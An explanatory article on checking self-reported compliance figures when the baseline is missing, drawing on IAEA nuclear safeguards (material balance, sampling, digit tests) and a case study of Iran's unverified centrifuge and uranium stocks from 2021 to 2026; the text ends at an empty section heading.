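# Checking self-reported compliance data when the audited party withholds the baseline

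## Declarations, baselines and the ways a baseline goes missing

Verification means finding out whether a state, firm or laboratory has followed a rule. In most fields it starts with a declaration, which is the audited party's own account of what it holds, did or did not do. For example, a government reports how much uranium it holds, a power station reports what came out of its chimney, or a company reports how many accidents it had. The verification body, which may be an inspectorate, regulator or auditor, needs a baseline to compare the declaration with. The baseline may be last year's stock, a production ledger, a sample of the genuine article or a full log of events.

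The audited party often controls both the declaration and the baseline. If it withholds the baseline, the verification body has nothing to compare the declared figure with. Inspectors have met this problem in arms control, nuclear safeguards, pollution control and anti-doping. Outside auditors of AI developers may face it too, since those companies keep most of the records of how they build and run their systems.

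Arms control illustrates how much verification depends on self-reporting. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes a pattern common in US–Russian treaties since the 1980s, in which the two sides exchange data about their forces and then send inspectors to confirm it. In the first 11 months of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged more than 1,700 notifications and carried out 33 inspections. Each also had satellites and radar, which don't depend on the other side's honesty. Even so, the Congressional Research Service calls verification "almost always a matter of judgment", because some uncertainty remains despite all the data.

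### A correct figure that nobody can check

Suppose a warehouse manager reports 400 crates in stock on 31 December, and an auditor counts 400. The auditor also wants to know whether anyone stole crates during the year. Delivery notes show 1,000 crates coming in and 900 going out. If the year opened with 300 crates, 400 should remain and nothing is missing. If it opened with 500, 600 should remain and 200 are missing. The manager has not reported the opening stock, and the count of 400 is consistent with either figure. A manager who supplies the opening figure late can also work backwards to 300, the only number that makes the records balance.

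Nuclear inspectors use the same check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies "safeguards", the technical measures that verify whether states keep their nuclear material out of weapons. The agency's safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), gives the material balance as an equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the physical inventory at the end. MUF is "material unaccounted for", the difference between the closing stock calculated from the records and the stock inspectors find. Without PB, the equation has two unknowns, PB and MUF, so any loss is consistent with some opening stock.

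The closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next, so an auditor who counts the crates this December has a baseline for next year but still lacks one for the year just ended.

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything the party should have declared. If the firm in the warehouse example keeps a second warehouse across town and leaves it off the list, its report of 400 crates is correct but incomplete. To check correctness, the auditor picks an entry in the list and looks for the crate. To check completeness, the auditor starts with evidence outside the list, such as a lorry, a rent bill or a building, and looks for a matching entry. Drawing a larger sample from the declared list does not help with completeness, because the list cannot contain what the firm left off.

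### How inspectors came to check completeness

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, each state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards and conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. For about twenty years the agency concentrated on whether states' declarations were correct. Inspectors went facility by facility, comparing declared material with records. They also looked for undeclared production inside declared facilities, particularly research reactors, but did not try to establish that a state had nothing undeclared elsewhere. In 1991 the agency uncovered a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq, which had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but had declared neither the programme nor all of its nuclear material.

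The IAEA's member states concluded that the inspectors had always had the necessary authority. The case rests on the wording of INFCIRC/153, the document on which the agreements are based. In paragraph 1 the state accepts safeguards on "all" nuclear material in "all" its peaceful nuclear activities. Paragraph 2 gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to that material. The drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspection to what the state reported. Two other provisions give inspectors some means of using this authority. Inspectors may visit any location where the state's first report, or an inspection to check that report, indicates nuclear material. They may also seek a special inspection, at places beyond the routine ones, if the state's information is not adequate for the agency to do its job.

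The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, acted on this reading in individual cases before stating it as a principle for all comprehensive agreements in 1995. In September 1991 it asked the agency to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory, and in February 1993 it called for access to two undeclared sites in North Korea.

A few states still contest the duty to check completeness. They argue that the early decisions concerned particular countries, that some were chairman's summaries rather than formal resolutions, and that the duty comes only from the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider routine access and whose model text dates from 1997. The Board was demanding completeness before anyone had proposed the protocol, which is strong evidence against the last argument. Against the first, the agreements with South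 Africa and North Korea are the same in substance as those with other states. Against the second, the Board has dealt with a case of non-compliance (Romania's, in 1992) by chairman's summary.

The objectors have a stronger case on means, because a comprehensive agreement alone gives inspectors few tools for finding what a state has hidden. The IAEA's own reporting reflects this. It draws its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities, only for states that also have an Additional Protocol in force. It first drew that conclusion in 1999. The agency looks for signs of undeclared material in every state with a comprehensive agreement, but as a matter of policy it will not report that there are none without the extra access the Protocol gives it.

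That conclusion means that the agency evaluated all the information it had and found no indication of undeclared material or activity, which is not proof that none exists. Hans Blix, the director general through this period, conceded that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance of that. He still thought it absurd to look only at declared sites, and compared doing so to searching for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there.

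### What can serve as a baseline

The most familiar baseline is an opening inventory. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must send the IAEA an initial report on all nuclear material subject to safeguards, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The agency builds its inventory for the state from that report and updates it afterwards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials* (2014) proposes a similar baseline for nuclear arsenals, an initial statement of quantities against which to compare later information. An opening inventory is itself a declaration, so until someone verifies it, comparing later figures with it tests only whether the party's own figures are consistent.

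Inspectors can also check a declared baseline against records of production and movement. Nuclear operators keep accounting records of every receipt, shipment and loss, which inspectors can use to work out how much material should be present on a given date. Operators also keep operating records, such as the heat a reactor has generated, which inspectors can use to estimate how much plutonium it made. If these records go back to the first day of production, inspectors can use them to detect a false opening inventory, because the stock must equal everything made minus everything removed.

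Sometimes the baseline is a reference object, an item of established identity whose measured properties other items must match. An inspector who is not allowed to open a warhead might compare the radiation from a sealed container with that from a warhead already accepted as genuine. The baseline can also be a set of measurements. The IAEA wipes surfaces at a nuclear site, analyses the traces and keeps the result as a "baseline environmental signature" for judging later samples.

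Checking compliance with rules about conduct requires a complete event log. If a company declares no accidents, only a log of everything that happened could confirm it. The log must be complete because one with ten entries deleted looks like the log of a quiet year. Some logs are better protected against deletion than others. The IAEA's electronic seals, for example, monitor a loop of cable continuously, record each opening and closing, and protect the data cryptographically.

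The comparison case differs from other baselines because nobody can record it. A factory that claims its new filter cut emissions by a third is comparing its emissions with what they would have been without the filter. An auditor has to estimate that alternative from the factory's earlier emissions or from similar factories that have no filter. The data for the estimate may be missing, like any other record. Even with complete data, the estimate depends on assumptions about what else changed.

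### Keeping a baseline alive

Verifying an inventory establishes what was there on the day of the count. To rely on that result later, inspectors need continuity of knowledge, which is an unbroken record of monitoring. IAEA inspectors maintain it by containment (a structure or container that prevents undetected access) and surveillance (cameras, sensors or their own observation). After measuring a drum of plutonium, they seal it. At the next visit they examine the seal, the way it is attached and the drum itself, and if all three are intact they can avoid measuring the contents again. Where re-measurement would be difficult, the agency normally uses two devices, so that the record continues if one fails. Inspectors can also seal material they have not yet measured, to "freeze" it until they can measure it.

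*Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, from Purdue University and two US national laboratories, predicts that the IAEA will rely more on such monitoring as new facilities open and nuclear activities spread to more countries.

A gap in the record does not mean that anything is missing. The IAEA ultimately resolves a broken seal or a failed camera by verifying the material again. This works for a drum that is still in the room, but much less well for items that people made and moved during the gap, because a new count gives the current total but not the number removed in the meantime. Inspectors have faced this problem in Iran since 2021.

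### Why the baseline is missing

A baseline can be missing because the party withholds it, because someone destroyed it, because nobody ever recorded it, or because showing it would reveal a legitimate secret. These cases look the same to the verification body, but what it should do next and what it may conclude depend heavily on the reason.

Withholding is the case where pressure can work. The party could produce the record, so a legal right of access or a penalty for refusing may bring it out. This is also the case where the absence is most likely to be evidence. The IAEA lists denial of access as a possible "anomaly", alongside tampering with its equipment, but only where the agency has a right to the information or the place. Refusing to provide something the party never owed is much weaker evidence. An anomaly may be a sign of diversion (moving material to a forbidden use), or it may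 simply prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion. A refusal on its own establishes only that the agency cannot reach a conclusion.

Penalties can't restore a destroyed record, so the verification body has to look for copies held by others or for physical traces of the activity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative uses the term "nuclear archeology" for validating past production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and urges states to preserve the old facilities, materials and documents this work depends on. What the loss of a record implies about the audited party depends largely on timing. Clearing files the week after an auditor writes is more suspicious than clearing them on a fixed schedule.

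Gaps where no record was ever made are more common than an outsider might expect, even for the most dangerous materials. When the US Department of Energy reconstructed fifty years of accounts for highly enriched uranium, it calculated a stock of 619.9 tonnes for September 1996. The accounting system introduced in 1965 gave 620.3. The totals are close, but the reconstruction counts 3.2 tonnes of "inventory differences" as removals, meaning material on which the books and the physical counts had not matched. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which reproduces the figures, elsewhere estimates that 250 tonnes is enough for more than 10,000 weapons; at that rate, 3.2 tonnes would make well over a hundred. The British account of plutonium at the Aldermaston weapons establishment lists 0.37 tonnes, out of a total of 17.12, as coming from "unidentified sites".

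Both governments published these gaps themselves, and neither gap is a sign of bad faith. The gaps suggest how closely an honest party with full access to its own files can reconcile its records. A verification body that finds a discrepancy of that size elsewhere has little reason to call it cheating, but it can't rule cheating out, because a diversion of the same size would leave the same gap. Demanding the missing record produces an estimate at best, and the useful thing to ask for is the estimate's margin of error.

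Legitimate secrecy is harder, because the record exists and the party has a good reason to withhold it, but a cheat could give the same reason. Nuclear weapon states are likely to declare how many warheads they have but not how much plutonium or uranium is inside them. Even a total can reveal something, because dividing it by the number of warheads gives an average per weapon, which is most informative for a state with a small arsenal of few designs. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that if declarations omit the warheads' contents, enough material for hundreds of weapons could go missing between the mass declared outside warheads and the number of warheads. It proposes, among other options, treating the weapons stock as a black box, where the state declares the total mass that went in but not how it divided that mass between storage and actual warheads. The remedy is to redesign the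 question so that the party can answer it safely. Until the verification body has offered such a question, it can infer very little from a refusal.

The audited party usually explains why the baseline is missing, so the explanation is another declaration that needs checking. A firm that is withholding a log may say that it never kept one. The verification body can sometimes test that claim by considering whether the firm could have operated without the information in the log. For example, an operator who had to refuel a reactor on schedule needed to know how much heat it had produced, and a warehouse that billed its customers by the crate must have counted the crates.

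## Testing the declaration on its own terms

An inspector who has no baseline still has the declaration, the ledgers behind it and, usually, the right to visit the declared sites. The inspector can check the ledgers' totals, measure the stock, open a random selection of containers and compare one report with another. Inspectors find plenty of errors this way, and they would find a clumsy fraud. But all these checks start from what the audited party chose to write down, which limits what inspectors can find, as simple arithmetic can show.

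### A balance with a false opening stock

A false opening stock can pass the material balance, MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE, without leaving a trace.

Suppose a plant declares an opening stock (PB) of 100 kg, additions (X) of 60 kg and removals (Y) of 40 kg. Inspectors measure a closing stock (PE) of 120 kg. The closing stock calculated from the declaration is also 100 + 60 − 40 = 120 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero.

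Now suppose the plant really opened with 130 kg, and the operator moved 30 kg to an undeclared store before the inspectors first came. The true closing stock is 150 kg, but the inspectors see only 120 kg. They have no other opening figure, so they start from the declared 100 kg, and MUF is again zero.

The trick works for any amount. If the operator hides H kilograms before the first count, the declared opening stock and the measured closing stock are both too low by H, and H cancels in the subtraction. No calculation on the four terms can therefore distinguish the honest plant from the dishonest one. Better instruments don't help, because the inspectors measured the 120 kg correctly. Waiting doesn't help either, because the 120 kg becomes next year's opening stock, and the books will keep balancing as long as the hidden material stays hidden.

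Inspectors avoid the problem when they arrive before the material does. *Verification* (Krass, 1985) describes how the IAEA keeps its own accounts for a plant, starting from the inventory it establishes when the plant opens. If the plant is empty then, inspectors can confirm by looking that the opening stock is zero. They have no such starting point in a state that has already been producing material for decades.

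### Putting limits on an unknown stock

Inspectors can learn something useful without knowing the opening stock exactly. In the invented plant, the hidden amount is whatever the true figures leave over:

hidden amount = (true PB + 60 − 40) − 120 = true PB − 100

Suppose evidence from outside the declaration, such as a supplier's invoices or a physical reconstruction of past production, puts the opening stock between 95 and 140 kg. The formula then puts the undeclared amount between −5 and 40 kg, but this amount cannot be negative. A plant that opened with 95 kg would have closed with 115 kg, and the inspectors found 120 kg. If the declared additions and removals are right, the plant must have opened with at least 100 kg, and the undeclared amount is between 0 and 40 kg.

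Whether that is good enough depends on how much material matters. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one nuclear explosive after allowing for manufacturing losses. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. If the plant handles plutonium, a limit of 40 kg leaves room for five significant quantities, while evidence that capped the opening stock at 107 kg would leave room for less than one. The verification body can do this calculation beforehand to determine how precise the outside evidence must be to be worth obtaining.

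The limit is only as accurate as the figures for additions and removals. If the plant might really have received 70 kg and shipped only 30, the largest possible hidden stock rises from 40 to 60 kg. The IAEA lists overstating shipments and discards, and understating receipts and production, among the known ways of concealing a diversion. An honest party can also have weak flow data. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, South Africa's uranium balance in the early 1990s could not establish that its declaration was complete, because its accounts lacked formal measurement controls for depleted uranium.

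### Losses that look like measurement error

The invented plant has perfect scales, but real plants do not. Inspectors can expect material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero only where the material comes in countable items such as fuel assemblies, and there any other value points to a mistake or missing material. Plants that process powder, liquid or gas should expect a nonzero MUF, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. Material also sticks to the inside of pipes and filters, where operators have to estimate it with models that are less accurate than ordinary measurements. They may recover some of it only when they dismantle the plant. An operator who reports exactly zero every year has probably calculated one of the terms by subtraction instead of measuring it, in which case the balance cannot show whether material is missing.

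Inspectors combine the errors in all four terms into one standard deviation, written σMUF, which describes the typical size of the error in the final figure. They then set an alarm threshold. If measurement errors follow the usual bell-shaped (normal) distribution, a threshold of 1.645 standard deviations produces a false alarm in 5% of honest plants. A real loss of L kilograms moves the expected MUF from zero up to L, but inspectors will still miss it if errors happen to pull the result back below the threshold. To hold such misses to 5% as well, L has to sit another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold:

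L = 1.645 σMUF + 1.645 σMUF ≈ 3.3 σMUF

With a standard deviation of 10 kg, the alarm threshold is about 16.5 kg, and inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it is about 33 kg or more. They would detect a loss of 16.5 kg half the time, and a loss of 8 kg, one significant quantity of plutonium, about one time in five. A state that wanted one bomb's worth of plutonium might well accept that risk.

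Lowering the false-alarm rate makes inspectors more likely to miss a real loss. The IAEA's 2001 glossary put the usual rate at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. At 1%, the same plant could lose almost 40 kg before inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing, and their chance of noticing an 8 kg loss would fall to about 6%.

The IAEA publishes the relative errors it expects when different kinds of plant close their material balance, based on operating experience up to the 1970s. For 1,000 kg of material, these errors give the following limits.

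| Type of plant | Expected error | Standard deviation on 1,000 kg | Loss detectable with 5% false alarms and 5% misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 2 kg | 7 kg |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 3 kg | 10 kg |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 5 kg | 16 kg |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% | 8 kg | 26 kg |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 10 kg | 33 kg |
| Separate scrap store | 4% | 40 kg | 130 kg |
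| Separate waste store | 25% | 250 kg | 820 kg |

The smallest loss inspectors can reliably detect grows with the size of the plant. If a reprocessing plant handled 5,000 kg of plutonium between two inventories, with the same 1% error, it could lose about 165 kg, or twenty significant quantities, before inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing. Accounting alone cannot give much assurance about a plant of that size, even if the operator is honest, which is one reason inspectors add seals and cameras.

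An operator can remove material, keep truthful records and rely on the loss passing for measurement error, which the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF". The operator can also adjust MUF through entries that nobody verifies, such as discards and transfers to waste. Suppose the operator declares that 20 kg of plutonium went into waste when only 12 kg did. If inspectors can measure the waste only to within 25%, the standard deviation on 20 kg is 5 kg, and the 8 kg overstatement falls just below the alarm threshold. The poorly measured parts of a plant are therefore the best places to hide a loss, even if they hold little of the material.

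Inspectors can improve their chance of detecting repeated losses by adding up material unaccounted for (MUF) over several periods. Suppose a plant's annual MUF has a standard deviation of 10 kg and someone removes 10 kg a year. Inspectors have only a 26% chance of noticing in any single year. Over ten years the loss reaches 100 kg. If each year's error is independent, the errors partly cancel and their combined standard deviation grows to only about 32 kg, so the chance of noticing rises to about 94%. If the error comes instead from a badly calibrated scale that nobody corrects, it accumulates as fast as the loss, and the chance after ten years is still 26%. Inspectors can reduce calibration error by testing the operator's instruments against their own standards. Even when the errors are independent, inspectors learn of the loss years after most of the material has gone.

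### Checking a random sample of the list

A balance tests totals. To test individual entries, inspectors take the operator's list of items, choose some at random and measure them. Suppose the list has 100 drums, of which 5 are false: the records say they are full and they are empty. The chance of missing all five is the number of ways to choose the sample from the 95 good drums, divided by the number of ways to choose it from all 100. For a list of N items with D false ones and a sample of n, the chance of picking at least one false item is:

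P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. This is the hypergeometric formula, which applies when inspectors do not check the same item twice. With 45 drums, the chance of missing all five is

(55 × 54 × 53 × 52 × 51) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 4.6%

so the inspectors have a 95.4% chance of finding at least one. With 44 drums they would fall just short of 95%. The IAEA plans its inspections with a simpler approximation, n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where β is the chance of a miss that it will accept. For this case the approximation gives 46. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, examined its accuracy as part of the agency's review of its statistical methods.

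The IAEA calculates how many items a state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity, so it does not have to guess how many are false. If each of the 100 drums should hold 2 kg of plutonium, the state would have to empty four to obtain the significant quantity of 8 kg. The agency commonly aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection, which by its formula would mean checking 6, 16 or 44 of the drums.

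A longer list may need many more checks or hardly any more, depending on whether inspectors want to detect a given percentage of false entries or a given amount. If 5% of a list of 1,000 drums is false, 59 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If only 5 of the 1,000 drums are false, inspectors need 451 checks for the same chance. An auditor of expense claims usually cares about the percentage and can use a small sample. Nuclear inspectors care about the amount, because 8 kg of plutonium is as dangerous from a large store as from a small one, and their sample has to grow almost in proportion to the stock.

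The formula also assumes that every item holds the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the case where items vary and the diverter empties as few of them as possible. If two of the drums held 4 kg each, a diverter could get 8 kg by emptying those two. The sample of 44 would include at least one emptied drum about 91% of the time if four were emptied, but only 69% of the time if two were.

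Inspectors who choose a false drum must also recognise that it is false. An empty drum is easy to spot, but a careful diverter might instead take 80 grams, or 4%, from each of the 100 drums and end up with the same 8 kg. Every drum is then false, but the inspectors have to detect that 4% of its contents is missing. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, instruments that measure a container's radiation or weight from outside have errors of 1 to 10%. Laboratory analysis of a sample is typically accurate to between 0.1 and 1%, but it requires access to specialised laboratories.

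Pooling the results can make up for imprecise instruments. If the instrument has a random error of 5%, a 4% shortfall in one drum could easily be measurement error. If inspectors measure 44 drums and average the differences, the random error on the average falls to about 0.75%, and an average shortfall of 4% stands out. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* analyses plans that add a test of the summed differences to the usual drum-by-drum test, because the sum is better at exposing small thefts from many items. Averaging does not correct an instrument that reads 4% low on every drum, so here too the inspectors depend on calibration.

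Inspectors must also make sure they don't count the same drum twice. Two stores could each declare 50 drums while holding only 80 between them. If inspectors visit on different days, the operator can move drums between the stores before each visit so that both counts come to 50. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" and may inspect both sites at the same time to prevent it. At fuel plants, it can make random visits at short notice and check against operating data that the operator has already submitted. For the same reason, the Nuclear Threat Initiative considers it infeasible to verify a national total of plutonium on its own. The state has to break the total down into identifiable batches at named places before inspectors can rule out seeing one batch several times.

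### What a clean sample leaves open

If all 45 drums in the sample are good, the inspectors can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5 of the 100 listed drums are empty, but they cannot say that none is. To be sure of finding a single empty drum among the 100, they would have to check all of them. NAPPO, the North American plant-health organisation, gives its inspectors the same warning about insects and diseases in imported goods: "Sampling can never prove that a pest is truly absent." A clean sample shows only that infestation is below a chosen level, with a chosen degree of confidence.

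A drum missing from the list has no chance of selection, whether the sample is 45 or 100. A plant-health inspector has an advantage here, because the sample comes from the boxes on the quay, including any the shipper forgot to mention. Nuclear inspectors can do the same inside a building they are free to walk around, by choosing drums on the floor and looking for each one in the records. The same formula gives the odds of finding an unlisted drum there, but the method cannot detect drums in areas the inspectors may not enter.

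### Comparing the party's reports with one another

Inspectors can also look for contradictions between records. At a nuclear plant, they compare the accounting records with the operating records, and both with the state's reports. The IAEA also compares records between sites, matching every reported shipment with a reported receipt, a procedure called transit matching. Twice a year it sends states a statement of the results and requests any follow-up information. It compares the amounts too. If one plant records sending 100 kg and the next measures 95 kg on arrival, inspectors can test the 5 kg difference against the expected measurement error, just as they test MUF.

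Cross-checks of this kind turn up many discrepancies, nearly all of which seem to be innocent. Krass reports that the IAEA found 420 "anomalies" in 1983, meaning discrepancies in the balance too large to be explained by measurement error. By the time the agency published its annual report, it had found a satisfactory explanation for all but one. This is reassuring about the declared material if the explanations were true, but inspectors probably had to rely on the operators for many of them. The figure also doesn't cover material that was never recorded.

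The value of a match between two records depends on who wrote them. If a single ministry prepares both the shipping report and the receiving report, their agreement shows only that the ministry keeps its records consistent. If the receiver is a foreign company with no reason to help, a forger must also persuade it to lie. A forger who falsifies one entry may need to alter the delivery note, the weighbridge record, the stock ledger and the power bill to match, and can easily forget one. Each extra record raises the chance of a mistake, unless the forger can generate them all from the same false total.

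Auditors sometimes look for a different kind of slip, in the digits themselves. In many collections of honest figures that range over several powers of ten, such as invoices from a few pounds to many thousands, small leading digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of figures that begin with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the declared figures should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Someone who makes up invoices may spread the leading digits too evenly. The test is useless where honest figures cover a narrow range. If a plant fills every drum to about 20 kg, nearly all the weights will begin with 1 or 2 whether or not anybody is cheating.

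The last digit is often more useful for such data. If a scale reads to a tenth of a kilogram and the weights vary by a few kilograms, each final digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often. In a set of 400 drum weights, that means about 40 times each. A clerk who invents weights may avoid 0 and 5 because they look too neat. If those two digits appear 20 times each and the other eight appear 45 times each, a chi-squared test gives a value of 25. Chance alone would produce a pattern at least that uneven only about three times in a thousand. With 40 weights and the same proportions, the value would be 2.5, which is well within what chance would produce. The auditor therefore needs a few hundred figures and must also rule out innocent explanations, such as staff rounding to the nearest half kilogram. Even then, the result only helps the auditor decide which ledgers to examine first.

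A careful forger can easily pass either test. Anyone who knows about the last-digit test can have a computer choose the last digits at random. Cutting every figure by a tenth leaves Benford's pattern intact, since the pattern does not depend on the units. An operator who hides diverted material in material unaccounted for (MUF) records true weights, so the digits look natural.

Omission is even easier, because someone who leaves 30 drums off a list of 130 does not have to invent any numbers. The other 100 entries are genuine, so they pass the digit tests. If the missing drums never appeared in any ledger, every recorded shipment will have a matching receipt, and an inspector who opens all 100 listed drums will find them full.

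## Recovering an account after monitoring has stopped: Iran, 2021 to 2026

A state can leave machines off a list as easily as it can leave off drums. Inspectors in Iran once had cameras, seals and frequent access, so they did not have to rely on the list. They lost these in two stages. In February 2021 Iran stopped letting the IAEA watch it make centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the inspectors left the country. Iran has kept them out of every bombed site since.

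The gaps in the uranium and centrifuge records need different remedies. Inspectors had a well-checked account of the uranium on the day the bombing began, but for more than five years they have had no account of what the centrifuge workshops produced.

### Centrifuges that nobody counted

The monitoring that ended in 2021 came mostly from the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline* (Schiff, 2026) explains that the agreement gave the IAEA continuous surveillance of centrifuge component production, live monitoring of enrichment and daily access to the enrichment plants. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran ended the monitoring under the agreement and stopped applying the Additional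 Protocol. By June 2022 it had removed the last of the agreement's surveillance equipment.

Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement stayed in force, so inspectors could still enter the enrichment plants and count the machines there. Before the strikes they had verified 125 full-sized cascades, or groups of connected centrifuges, containing more than 20,000 machines. That figure comes from Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, whose author used to head verification and security policy at the agency. But inspectors could not count what left the workshops. The number of machines Iran has added to stores elsewhere since February 2021 is

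machines elsewhere = machines built − machines installed − machines broken or scrapped

and inspectors had good figures only for the machines installed.

Schiff reports a calculation by Iran Watch, a research project that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, for February 2021 to May 2025. If Iran's workshops made 10% more machines than its declared plants installed, inspectors would have no account of more than 1,300 advanced centrifuges. This implies that the plants installed about 13,000 machines in that time, which roughly matches another estimate. *A New Baseline to Prevent a Nuclear Iran* (Ruhe, 2026) says that Iran tripled the number of centrifuges at its known enrichment sites over the same years. Tripling to 20,000 means adding about 13,300, and a tenth of that is 1,330.

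The 10% is an assumption, and the estimated hidden stock is proportional to it. At 5% the stock would be about 650 machines, and at 20% about 2,600. The calculation can't show that Iran has a hidden stock, but it can show how small an amount of unrecorded production would matter. Ruhe estimates that 350 IR-6 machines, the most advanced type that Iran operates, could turn uranium enriched to 60% into one bomb's worth of weapons-grade material in perhaps two weeks. Because 350 is less than 3% of 13,000, inspectors would have to reconstruct four years of factory output to within 2 or 3% to rule out a plant of that size, and they are unlikely to get that close.

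Iran probably had some spare centrifuges. In late 2024 it announced that it would nearly triple the number of IR-6 centrifuges in operation, which Ruhe estimated meant that it had about 7,000 more ready to install. The announcement may have been a bluff, and Iran may have installed some of the machines before the war. Still, an operator that has to replace broken machines would normally keep spares, so zero seems the least plausible figure for the stock.

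To run a secret plant, Iran would need centrifuges and would also have to connect them into cascades and supply uranium gas, power and cooling, which Schiff expects to be slow in wartime. She thinks the harder question is whether Iran had already built such a plant before the strikes. Asked in 2023 whether Iran had diverted centrifuges, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, answered, "We don't know." The agency says its knowledge of centrifuge production and stocks since 2021 is "not possible to restore", and says the same of its knowledge of heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

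### Uranium last checked in June 2025

The IAEA had a much better account of the enriched uranium. Its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026) gives an estimate for 13 June 2025, the day Israel's attacks began. Most of the material was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas.

| Material | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Hexafluoride enriched up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
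| Hexafluoride enriched up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Hexafluoride enriched up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Hexafluoride enriched up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

The agency based the estimate on what Iran had reported up to 12 June, its earlier verification and the plants' past operating records. It does not explain how much of the total comes from each source. However, it had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg (98%) of the most sensitive material. The other 8 kg is probably what the plants had produced since the last check, which the agency would have had to estimate from operating records. Those 8 kg contain at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, less than a fifth of a significant quantity, while the full 440.9 kg contain up to 265 kg, more than ten significant quantities.

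Ruhe writes that inspectors could not verify Iran's total stock after February 2021 and relied largely on Iranian numbers. The total was an estimate, but the claim does not apply to the 60% material, nearly all of which the agency had verified.

As the strikes began, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and would explain them later. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo under which Iran would report on the bombed sites and the material in them. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the agency found in November that Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement. Iran formally terminated it on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution calling for information and access.

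Without a new report, the agency still uses the old figures. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 the agency could not locate 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. The second figure equals the sum of the first three rows of the table. Both figures are for the stock on one day in June 2025, before anyone bombed, moved or recovered any of it.

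Araghchi has said that the enriched uranium is "under the rubble". In March 2026 Grossi suggested that most of the 60% material lay beneath Isfahan and Natanz, but he thought it "logical to presume" that Iran had moved some material before the strikes. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Even if that is right, up to 240 kg could be elsewhere, enough for more than five significant quantities. Ruhe cites reports from July 2026 that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved some of the uranium to Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz that the IAEA has never inspected.

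The new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in June 2025, just before the war, belongs to both gaps. The attacks prevented the planned first inspection, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the design information at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran if Iran did not want inspectors at the site, but Iran has not let it inspect the plant. By November the agency was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

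### What satellite images add

Since it lost access to Iran's sites, the agency has watched them through commercial satellite images. These are good evidence of damage. For example, Iran reported an attack on its heavy water plant at Khondab on 27 March 2026, and two days later the agency saw severe damage there. The images also show outdoor activity. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%, and requested an inspection on that basis.

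Satellite images cannot identify what a vehicle carries. In June 2025 satellites photographed a convoy moving blue barrels from Isfahan, and some analysts took this as evidence that Iran was moving enriched uranium. Schiff cautions that the images alone do not establish what was in the barrels or where they went. The agency also has to know where to look. Iran says the new Isfahan plant was attacked, and the agency cannot check this by satellite because it doesn't know where the plant is.

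Images might support a more limited conclusion about buried material. US missiles collapsed the entrances to the Isfahan tunnels in June 2025, so if frequent images showed that nobody had reopened them, whatever was inside would probably still be there. But analysts would need to know every entrance, and the images would not show how much uranium was inside when the entrances collapsed.

Images are even less help with centrifuges, because people build and store them indoors. Analysts have used pictures of construction at Pickaxe Mountain to estimate that a factory there could assemble thousands of centrifuges a year, but the factory may have assembled none.

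### Rebuilding the two accounts

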